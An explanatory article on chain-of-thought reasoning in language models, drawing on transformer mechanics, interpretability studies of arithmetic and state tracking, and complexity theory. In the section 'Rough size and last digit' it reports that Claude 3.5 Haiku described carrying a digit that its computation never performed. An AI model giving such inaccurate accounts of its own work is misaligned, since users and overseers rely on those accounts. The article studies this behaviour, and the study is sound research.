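# Chain-of-thought reasoning: explicit procedure or a chain of learned heuristics?

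## What a reasoning model does between question and answer

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the practice of having a language model write out intermediate steps between a question and its answer. A language model is a neural network that extends a text by predicting what comes next, and it answers questions the same way. It often fails on problems that take several steps if it has to answer at once, and fails less often if it writes the steps first. These written steps are called the chain of thought, or trace. A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, gives a length of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Almost all researchers agree that traces raise accuracy, but they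 disagree about what the writing contributes to the computation.

### One forward pass

Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or digits. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers thousands of entries long in a large model, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, commonly several dozen. Each layer updates the vector at every text position in two steps.

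The first move is attention, which carries information from one position to another. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give a formal definition for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Leaving out the indices for layers and for the several copies of attention that run side by side, it comes to this:

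aᵢ = Σⱼ (s(hᵢ, hⱼ) / Zᵢ) · v(hⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the vector at position i, s(hᵢ, hⱼ) is a score for how much position j matters to position i, Zᵢ is the sum of those scores, and v(hⱼ) is the information that position j supplies. The sum covers only positions up to i, so no position can use text that comes after it. In "29 + 57 =", attention can combine information from the 9 and the 7 at the equals sign.

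The second move happens at each position separately, in a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. If the sum is low, the neuron adds almost nothing to the vector, and if it is high, the neuron adds its own fixed pattern of numbers. One neuron might respond when the vector at the equals sign encodes a 9 and a 7, and push the result towards ending in 6. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and software uses those scores to pick one token. The computation from the text so far to a prediction of the next token is called a forward pass.

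The number of layers in a network limits how many dependent operations it can do in one forward pass, however long the question is. Each layer processes all positions in parallel and can use only what the layer below it has finished. To compute ((7 × 3) + 5) × 2, unless the network has memorised the whole expression, one layer has to produce 21 before a later layer can add 5, and the final multiplication has to wait for a layer to produce 26. Adding neurons to a layer allows more operations in parallel but not a longer chain of dependent ones.

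The limit applies to steps that depend on earlier ones, and a long calculation may have few of these in sequence. Adding eight numbers from left to right takes seven additions in a row, but adding them in pairs takes only three rounds. Some tasks seem to allow no such regrouping. Merrill and Sabharwal build on proofs that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, transformers that answer without intermediate steps cannot solve certain simple sequential problems for inputs of every length.

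A model does the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question, whether the token is a full stop or the answer to an exam problem. *Why We Think* (Weng, 2025) estimates this at roughly two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers set in training.

### Writing a result down and reading it back

The way round the limit is to run the network again. Once the software has picked a token, it adds that token to the end of the text and starts the next pass on the lengthened text. Merrill and Sabharwal write f for the function from a text to its next token, and a dot for joining the two:

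f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

The function f stays the same from pass to pass, and only the text changes.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. Asked how many apples the cafeteria had, the model gave 27 when it answered at once. When the prompt led it to write its steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. To get this right without a trace, a single forward pass must do both operations in successive layers. With the trace, the pass that writes the 3 needs only one subtraction, and the pass that writes the 9 receives the 3 from the text as an ordinary input to its first layer.

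As a reasoning model writes, it keeps both the text so far and the vectors inside the network (its activations) for every earlier position, and later passes can attend to these vectors. But attention in layer 20 works on what layer 19 produced, whatever the position, so information carried in activations can only move to higher layers. Information from the last layer can return to the first only through the written token. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, far less than a vector of thousands of numbers can hold. However, each new token passes through all the layers again, so the longest possible chain of dependent operations grows with the length of the trace. A 60-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can, in principle, use a chain of 60,000 layers.

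Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Show Your Work* that the narrowness also has a benefit. Small errors tend to build up when a network passes approximate values along many steps. Writing a token rounds the value off, so a vector that is nearly a 3 becomes exactly a 3. If the vector is wrongly closer to a 4, it becomes exactly a 4, and the later steps build on that error. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the written token as a kind of recurrent state, meaning the intermediate information that the next step needs, such as the 3 apples left after lunch.

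### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Weng traces the idea of producing intermediate steps for mathematics problems to work by Ling and colleagues in 2017. Nye and colleagues gave a clear computational reason for it in 2021. A model that must answer in one pass has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot spend more computation on harder problems. Without changing the network, they trained models to write their working in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For addition, they trained models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models solved these sums with a scratchpad, but without one even the largest failed to learn the task.

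The gains on other tasks were smaller. On evaluating polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy after training from 31.8% to 50.7%, and on predicting the output of short synthetic Python programs it raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. On human-written programs, with only 374 tasks to train on, the scratchpad did worse than direct answers, at 5% against 10%. It did better than direct answers once Nye and colleagues added more training data, including model-generated programs. A model has to learn to write the intermediate steps before they can help, and in these experiments people or a Python interpreter supplied the steps it learned from.

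Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that large models needed no special training to write out their reasoning. They placed eight worked examples before a question, each with its reasoning written in ordinary sentences, and the model continued in the same way. They called this a chain of thought, "a series of intermediate natural language reasoning steps that lead to the final output". On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. The gain appeared only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models of that time wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. Models of all sizes gained little or nothing on single-step problems.

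In the same paper, Wei and colleagues ran two controls to test why the method works. In one, the models wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem required instead of reasoning, and accuracy stayed at about the level of answering directly. So for models guided only by a prompt, extra passes without content did not help. Accuracy also stayed at about that level when the reasoning came after the answer. The team then examined 50 randomly chosen traces from one model that had ended in the right answer, and found 48 of them logically and mathematically correct. This is what one would expect if the trace produced the answer, but it does not prove that it did, and Wei and colleagues left open what computation supports an answer.

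Reinforcement learning changed where traces come from. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a selective American school mathematics exam, with a single attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. It also reports that accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on the trace. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm.

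The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model, R1-Zero, started from a language model with no training on worked solutions. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The score depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning appeared between the required markers, not on what the reasoning said. During training, accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and the reasoning traces grew steadily longer. The traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and DeepSeek added further stages of training, partly to make them readable, before it released R1.

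### Heuristic or explicit procedure

An accurate model that writes neat steps may be using heuristics or an explicit procedure. A heuristic is a learned rule that gives the right output, or makes it more likely, on only some inputs. For 29 + 57, one such rule might be that a number near 30 plus a number near 57 gives a sum in the eighties. This is right for 29 + 57, which is 86, but wrong for 32 + 59, which is 91. An explicit procedure is one finite set of rules that, applied step by step, gives the right answer for inputs of every length. School long addition is one, and Nye and colleagues used 29 + 57 to teach it. First, 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0, so the result is 86. The same rules add fifty-digit numbers, and only the carry passes from one column to the next.

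An explicit procedure and a chain of learned heuristics are easy to confuse from the outside. Long addition needs only 200 digit facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, and a network may store them as a table. If all 200 entries are right and each pass picks out the correct column and carry, the model is still following an explicit procedure. If a few entries are wrong, or the network finds the column by a rule that fails on longer numbers, the model is stringing heuristics together, even though its trace looks the same on short sums.

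So the question is whether written steps replace the heuristic computation of a single pass with an explicit procedure, or only put heuristic steps in a row. Researchers have given three answers:

- On the first view, written steps run an explicit procedure, because the text supplies the memory that a stack of layers lacks and each pass then has only one simple step to carry out.
- On the second view, written steps chain learned heuristics, so that a trace resembles a derivation while each step in it comes from patterns in the training data.
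- On the third view, the text is not where the reasoning happens: the decisive work goes on in the activations, and the tokens may help for reasons that have little to do with their meaning.

Some researchers don't fit neatly under one of these views. Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quotes several people in the debate. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University combines the second view with the third. His working hypothesis is that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval" from their training data, and he also likens traces to mumbling that jogs the memory. William Merrill co-wrote the theorems about written tokens as state, but he told the magazine that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". His two positions are compatible because the theorems concern what a transformer can do with a trace, and a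 trained model may do something else.

### Why the evidence comes from small and open models

Researchers trying to settle such a question would want to read the traces of the strongest models, alter them, and watch the activations while the models work. Outsiders can do none of this with the main commercial systems. OpenAI has hidden o1's raw traces from users since launch and shows them a summary written by a model. In 2024 it explained that it wanted to monitor the traces for signs of problems such as manipulation, which meant not training them to comply with policy or user preferences, and that it did not want to show users this unfiltered text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

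Other companies have adopted the same practice. Google keeps the raw thoughts of its Gemini models and gives developers summaries. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full trace, but from Claude 4 on customers get a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, that a different model writes the summaries, and that the aim is to prevent misuse. Unless the developer asks for the summary, Anthropic's newer models return an empty field with an encrypted copy of the reasoning. If a developer puts other text in that field and sends it back, the server ignores it. Developers therefore can't run the simplest experiment, which is to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

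A published chain of thought is not always the model's original trace. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI afterward told Quanta Magazine, "We have released the chain of thought." The magazine noted that the company had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts had made with the help of another OpenAI model.

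Researchers therefore work mostly with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run the network, record its activations and edit its trace halfway through. DeepSeek released R1 and several smaller models in this form. OpenAI has an open-weight model too, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass that model's raw trace on to users, but adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now. In other experiments, researchers train small networks on a single task, such as addition, and control every example the network sees.

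All the researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially those on smaller open models, may not always hold for the newest commercial ones. Bubeck goes further and attributes some well-known failures to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He may be right, but nobody outside the companies can check without the raw traces.

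## How one forward pass adds numbers and tracks state

Each step of a trace comes from one or a few forward passes, so the kind of reasoning a trace can carry out depends on what a single pass does. Researchers study this by giving models small problems to answer without writing out steps, then following the activations from the question to the answer. Arithmetic is a popular test because the answers are undisputed and the school method is easy to recognise. All the models below are open-weight or built for research, except one commercial model studied by its own developer.

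### Many small rules for one sum

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether models solve arithmetic problems with a general method or from memory. They tested four open-weight models of 6 to 70 billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B) without giving them extra training on arithmetic. The problems were bare strings such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations and numbers up to 300. These models represent each such number as a single token, and the team kept only problems whose answer is also a single token. One pass therefore has to produce the whole answer, and the input contains no separate digits for a column method to work on.

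The team used activation patching to find the parts of the network that do arithmetic. They ran a model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and stored the activations. They then ran it on 226 − 68 and replaced the output of a single component with the stored value. If this made the correct answer, 158, less likely or the first problem's answer, 38, more likely, that component contributed to the calculation. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads (the parallel copies of attention within a layer) carry the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign, where the MLPs in the second half of the network compute the result. When the team replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on their measure.

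Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough. For each one, the team plotted how strongly it fires for every pair of operands and checked which number tokens its output promotes. Many of the plots show a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to a remainder, such as when the result of a subtraction is divisible by 8, or to a digit in a certain place, such as a 6 in the tens column of a sum. Some fire when the two operands are equal, and in subtraction these promote the answer 0. Neurons that depend on only one operand often seem to prepare information for later layers. The team matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

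Many neurons together compute 226 − 68. Each adds a little to the scores of the tokens that fit its pattern, and 158 gets the highest total. As a simplified example, suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two patterns, and of these only 158 fits the third. The real circuit has many more rules, and some of them are unreliable.

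The team tested the account by setting neurons to zero. They first switched off all the neurons of one type, such as those for an even first operand, as in 226 − 68. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on problems that fit the rule, and by less on problems that did not. It did not fall further partly because each problem fits several rules. In another test, they worked out which rules should apply to a single problem and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off equally many neurons for unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The second test is more convincing because the team had to predict which neurons mattered and could have been wrong.

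Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals during its training and found that the heuristics appeared early, with no sign of an older mechanism that they had replaced. Llama3-8B answered 97% of the additions and 84% of the multiplications correctly. The problems it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than the problems it got right, so a shortage of heuristics does not explain its mistakes. However, those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer.

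The study's main weakness is that the team chose the types of rule by eye, as they acknowledge. Their list includes ranges, eleven possible divisors and a large set of digit patterns, and a neuron counted as a match if the problems that activated it most strongly overlapped with the rule's by at least 60%. A neuron that does something else could pass that test. They also warn that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently.

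### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, Anthropic published a similar analysis of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using up to 30 million "features", which are easier to interpret than single neurons. For a given prompt, they could then trace which features increase the activity of which others as the model computes its answer.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found two parallel paths for 36 + 59. One estimates the rough size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other computes the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths raise the probability of 95.

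Neither path computes a carry. The rough path makes one unnecessary, because it only has to be accurate enough to pick between 85, 95 and 105. An estimate of 92 is closest to 95, but 89 would have led to 85. Estimating a sum to within five is not hard for two-digit numbers, but for a sum in the billions it would require getting about nine digits right, which means doing nearly all of the addition.

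The last-digit path is more general. The researchers found the same feature for 6 plus 9 active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of a journal's volume 36, which was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. So the model has something like the table of digit sums used in long addition, and uses it well beyond problems that look like arithmetic.

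The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they checked the pass that had produced 95, they found the same features as before, and none for carrying the 1. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do sums through a separate process that adjusted its parameters until its predictions were right.

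There are two reasons for caution. The imitation network misses about a fifth of the MLPs' output, by the researchers' own measure, so they may have missed some paths. The model also wrote its description after the answer, when the text could no longer help produce it. A reasoning model writes its steps before its answer, so this false description does not show that a reasoning trace is false in the same way.

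### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models do run a real algorithm, and two of their three models are ones that Nikankin and colleagues had studied. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B sums of numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They began with how the network stores a number, and fitted the activations for a number a with this formula:

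helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

C is a matrix estimated from the activations, and T₁ to T₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry grows with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand that goes round a dial once every T units. The T = 10 dial shows the last digit, and the T = 2 dial shows whether the number is odd or even. Together the entries trace a helix, a curve that moves forward while it goes round.

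Adding two numbers then means adding angles. On the dial of ten, each unit is 36 degrees, so for 36 + 59 the 6 is at 216 degrees and the 9 at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. On the dial of a hundred, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 at 212.4. They add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The dial of a hundred gives the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers are so close together on it that small errors matter. Numbers are farther apart on the dial of ten, so it can determine the last digit. This method is called the Clock algorithm, a name taken from earlier work on very small networks.

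Their best evidence comes from patching. They ran GPT-J on one problem, replaced its activations for the first number with the helix formula's values for a different number, and measured how much the score of the corresponding answer rose. Copying the full activations raised it by 8.34, and the helix, with only nine terms, raised it by 7.21. Nine terms from principal component analysis, a standard statistical summary of the activations, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by 3.09. So the helix holds most of the information that the model uses for addition.

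In GPT-J, attention heads carry the two helices to the equals sign, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer token. The gap is in the middle step. Adding two vectors doesn't add their angles. The network needs something like the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find that computation in the model. They allow that the Clock may be one method among several, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. The helix also did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, on multiplying by 1.5 and on a simple equation.

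The helix and bag-of-heuristics accounts are more compatible than they look. A neuron that fires near a certain position on the helix's period-5 circle responds to numbers that leave a certain remainder when divided by 5. Its activity fits a remainder heuristic, even though its input comes from the helix. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also resemble a coarse periodic component and a fine one, although Anthropic's researchers found some features that no periodic component explains, such as one for numbers that begin with 95. Researchers still dispute whether the neurons are a loose collection of rules that happen to favour the same answer or the parts of an organised adder.

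### One adder for numbers, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) presents good evidence for an organised adder in Llama3.1-8B. For example, when asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 with its ordinary decimal adder to get 14, then turns 14 into February in later layers. Earlier work had shown that models represent the months in a circle, but the model does not find the answer by moving six places round it.

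The team showed this by copying part of the activations at layer 18 from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. The model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. When they copied activations the other way, from questions about months into plain sums, the model never answered with a month. In over 60% of these cases it gave the number that the months add up to, or that number plus 100, so six months after August came out as 14 or 114.

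A set of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, does this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum modulo a particular number, such as 2, 5 or 10. This grouping shows that the neurons are not a loose bag of heuristics, at least for small sums in one model, though they would look like unrelated rules if plotted one at a time. It doesn't show that these modular sums are the whole mechanism, because the team had to amplify them tenfold to steer the model's answers.

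In the month questions, a single pass also computes an intermediate result and then uses it. On some questions the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, the team found the right sum, 30, inside the model in 63% of their tests. The model had done the addition but failed to convert the result into a month.

Even a tidy adder of this kind is not an explicit procedure, because it works only on numbers that fit in one token. Networks can learn procedures for longer numbers if their training requires it. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, verified the complete algorithm of a small transformer trained on n-digit addition, including how it handles rare cases. However, that model produces its answer one token at a time, with a new forward pass for each token.

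### Following a shuffle

To add numbers, a model has to keep track of at most a carry. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a task with much more state, in which the model has to give the order of a row of objects after a series of shuffles. One can rewrite many other problems, such as evaluating a true-or-false expression, as a series of shuffles of five objects. The team trained language models on about a million sequences of 100 shuffles, with three or five objects. After each shuffle, the model had to predict the current order without seeing its earlier predictions.

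The obvious method is to apply the shuffles one at a time, each in its own layer, but then a network with a dozen layers could follow only a dozen shuffles. A faster method works in pairs, as with a sum of eight numbers, because two neighbouring shuffles combine into a single one whatever came before them:

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

If each layer does one round of merging, then after l layers each position holds the combined effect of the last 2ˡ shuffles, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm.

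A shortcut also gives part of the answer. Any rearrangement can be built from swaps of two objects, and for a given rearrangement the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. A network can find out whether the final order is even or odd just by counting the odd shuffles, which it can do for the whole sequence in a few layers. This rules out half of the possible orders, leaving three of the six when there are three objects.

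The team worked out what results each candidate method should produce under patching and probing. Probing uses a small classifier to predict the current order from the activations at each layer. The trained models fell into two groups. Some merged shuffles into longer and longer blocks. Others first worked out whether the order was even or odd, then found the rest by a similar kind of merging. The team found no evidence that any model went through the shuffles one by one.

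Chance and training history determine which of the two a model learns. GPT-2 models split about evenly, and changing the order of the training examples could by itself change the result. Pythia models tended to learn plain merging if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the even-or-odd shortcut if they started from scratch. Models trained to predict even or odd before anything else went on to use the shortcut.

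Models that use plain merging tend to stay accurate on longer sequences than models that use the shortcut, though both kinds are almost perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then fail abruptly. In models with the shortcut, the even-or-odd part stays right at lengths where the full order is already wrong. The shortcut itself is valid, but the rest of the computation fails, and Li and colleagues describe that part as brittle and perhaps based on memorised cases.

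Plain merging is the closest to an explicit procedure among the mechanisms researchers have found inside a single pass, because its rule is correct for sequences of any length. But the models learned a version that works only for about the lengths they had seen. Li and colleagues note that their measurements fit the associative algorithm but do not prove that a model uses exactly that algorithm. They also leave open whether models follow the events of a story in the same way.

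### A forward pass inside a trace

These models answered without writing out steps, so it isn't clear what the results imply for models that do. Heuristics may also produce each written step, but the steps can be far easier than the problems in these studies. A model that gets 97% of additions right on numbers up to 300 might well get all 200 single-digit sums used in school addition right, with and without a carry. Its trace could then be an explicit procedure even though a bag of heuristics produced each step.

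Written steps also seem to help when a single pass would work out an intermediate result too late to use it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how models combine several steps. To name the mother of a song's singer, a model has to identify the singer in its early layers so that later layers can look up the mother. Many failures happen because the model identifies the singer too late, and researchers have repaired some of them by feeding late activations back into earlier layers. Writing down the singer's name has much the same effect, as writing the 3 did in the cafeteria problem. The survey also describes attention heads, in models that write steps, that look back at the latest step and carry its result into the next one.

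But a model can write steps without using them. The shuffling models merged blocks of shuffles, whereas a person would list the order after each one, so the computation inside a pass can differ in kind from the steps a person would write. A model that writes out 36 + 59 in columns still has the original question in its text, and its rough-size and last-digit paths could compute 95 before it writes the carry. The digits it writes would then match those of long addition without having been computed that way.

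## The first view: written steps run an explicit procedure

On the first view, a model that writes out the steps of long addition is usually performing long addition. The text serves as memory, and each forward pass reads the current state, applies a simple rule, and writes the next state. It matters little that each pass uses a bag of heuristics, as long as it gets its one easy step right.

Theorists have done most to support this view. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that a trace lets a model carry out more operations in sequence than its layers allow. (This is not the team of Li, Guo and Andreas, who studied the shuffling models.) Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much power a trace of a given length adds to a model. Neither team claims that commercial models use their traces this way, though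 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI comes close to claiming it. Quanta Magazine asked him whether the model that solved the unit distance problem had relied on anything outside its trace, such as the proof-checking program Lean. He replied, "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," and added that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

### Four swaps of five objects

A small puzzle shows what the trace contributes. Five objects stand in a row, A B C D E, and the question lists four swaps. A model with a trace can write out the whole row after each one:

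| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Places 3 and 5 | B E A D C |
| Places 1 and 4 | D E A B C |

To write one letter of a new row, the model checks whether that place takes part in the current swap. If it does, the model copies the letter from the other place in the swap in the row above; otherwise, it copies the letter from the same place in that row. This is an explicit procedure that uses the same rule for the four-thousandth swap as for the first, and its state is the latest row, so the model can ignore all earlier rows.

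A model that has to answer at once must keep the row in its activations, but it can handle more than one swap per layer by merging consecutive swaps, as the trained shuffling models did. The first two swaps together take the objects from places 2, 5, 3, 4, 1, and the last two take them from places 4, 2, 5, 1, 3. The network merges these lists by using the second to pick entries from the first. The 4th entry of the first list is 4, the 2nd is 5, the 5th is 1, the 1st is 2 and the 3rd is 3. The merged list, 4 5 1 2 3, turns A B C D E into D E A B C, the same answer as before.

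Merging saves layers but makes each step harder. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so a merging rule has to cover 14,400 pairs of orders, whereas the trace requires only copying. Each doubling of the number of swaps also adds a round of merging, so any fixed number of layers is too few beyond some length. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that no other method can handle series of every length with a fixed number of layers, and the case for the first view relies on that conjecture.

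### Four classes of problems

The theorems classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. Two of the classes are defined using Boolean circuits, networks of gates that each take in 0s and 1s and output a single 0 or 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length. The other two classes are defined using Turing machines, idealised computers with a finite list of states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time.

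- **AC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at the same depth for every input length. A gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length. Such circuits cannot work out parity, that is, whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s.
- **TC⁰** also allows majority gates, which put out 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. These circuits can count, so they can find the parity of a string and multiply long numbers.
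- **L** contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For an input of a million symbols, that is enough for a few 20-bit counters but not for a copy of the input.
- **P** contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

Each class contains the one before it, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that mathematicians have proved only the step from AC⁰ to TC⁰ to be a real increase. Nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ and P are the same class, although few theorists believe it. Most theorems about what a model cannot do without a trace therefore depend on an unproved conjecture. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a 2024 proof by Chen and colleagues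 was the first to set limits on multi-layer transformers without such a conjecture.

Theorists use five objects in this puzzle because TC⁰ circuits, which have fixed depth, are enough for four or fewer. In 1986, David Barrington proved that composing a series of rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Merging the rearrangements in pairs is one method with this depth. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as theorists conjecture, no family of TC⁰ circuits can compose such series at every length.

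### The limits of a single pass

A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs replace each attention sum and each neuron with a small circuit. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages over many positions. Since the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit has a fixed depth.

These proofs depend on how precisely the network stores its numbers. The usual assumption is logarithmic precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text length. This is just enough to hold a position in the text or a count of tokens. Li and colleagues consider it generous. Llama 2, an open-weight model that reads up to 4,096 tokens, uses a 16-bit format that has no number between 256 and 258, so it cannot give exactly equal weight to 257 tokens. Li and colleagues proved that with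 a fixed number of bits, a single pass can compute only functions in AC⁰, so on long enough inputs it cannot even find the parity of a string.

Their proof also accounts for the fact that real hardware rounds after every addition, so the sum of a long list depends on the order of the additions. Earlier proofs had assumed that the network adds everything exactly and rounds once at the end.

All these results concern a network of fixed size whose inputs grow without limit. They show that a single pass must eventually fail, but they don't give the input length at which a 60-layer model begins to fail. So they don't show that a real model needs a trace for the questions people ask it.

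### A token for each step of a machine

To prove that a trace removes the limit, Merrill and Sabharwal choose a transformer's weights by hand so that it imitates another machine. The simplest such machine is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. The puzzle fits this form, with the 120 possible orders as states and a table of how each swap changes each order.

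The transformer first reads the whole input, then writes one token for each input symbol, naming the state the machine has reached. To write the next state, a forward pass needs the previous state, which is the token just written, and the next symbol to process. It finds that symbol by counting the states in the trace and looking up the input symbol with the matching number. An MLP then applies the machine's transition table. After the last symbol, the transformer writes one more token that gives the verdict.

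The difficult part is the matching, because attention computes averages and not counts. A count of 3 appears as 3/10 at the tenth position in the text and as 3/4 at the fourth, so a direct comparison fails. Merrill and Sabharwal get round this with a device they call the layer-norm hash. Transformers routinely rescale vectors to a standard length, an operation called layer normalisation. If the network builds the vector (x, y, −x, −y) and rescales it, only the ratio of x to y survives:

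φ(x/i, 1/i) = φ(x, 1)

Here φ is the rescaled vector and i is the position. The pair 3/10 and 1/10 gives the same result as the pair 3/4 and 1/4, which is (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20. Two positions with the same count therefore get identical vectors, and an attention head that selects the best match finds the right symbol.

A Turing machine is harder to imitate because its tape can hold far more than one token can record. Each token therefore records only what changed in one step: the state the machine entered, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The tape can be rebuilt from these tokens, just as a chess position can be rebuilt from a list of moves. To take the next step, a pass has to find only the symbol under the head. It adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then. Suppose the head starts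 at cell 0 and moves right, right and left. It is now at cell 1, where it last was at the second step, so the pass reads the symbol from the second token.

Jorge Pérez and colleagues had already used one token per machine step in a proof. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls that proof the fundamental work on the question. Merrill and Sabharwal's version does without the unbounded position numbers that the earlier proof needed, which a transformer with layer normalisation cannot represent.

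Li and colleagues simulate a circuit instead of a machine. They order the gates so that each comes after the ones that feed it, and the trace lists the gates' outputs in that order. For each token, the forward pass attends to the earlier values it needs, computes AND, OR or NOT, and writes 0 or 1. A circuit with T gates therefore takes about T tokens. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to each result returning to the first layer as a fresh input, like the 3 in the cafeteria problem.

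This also explains, in their view, why a row of dots did not help Wei and colleagues' models: the dots bring no intermediate result back to the first layer. (Networks trained to use such filler tokens can behave differently.)

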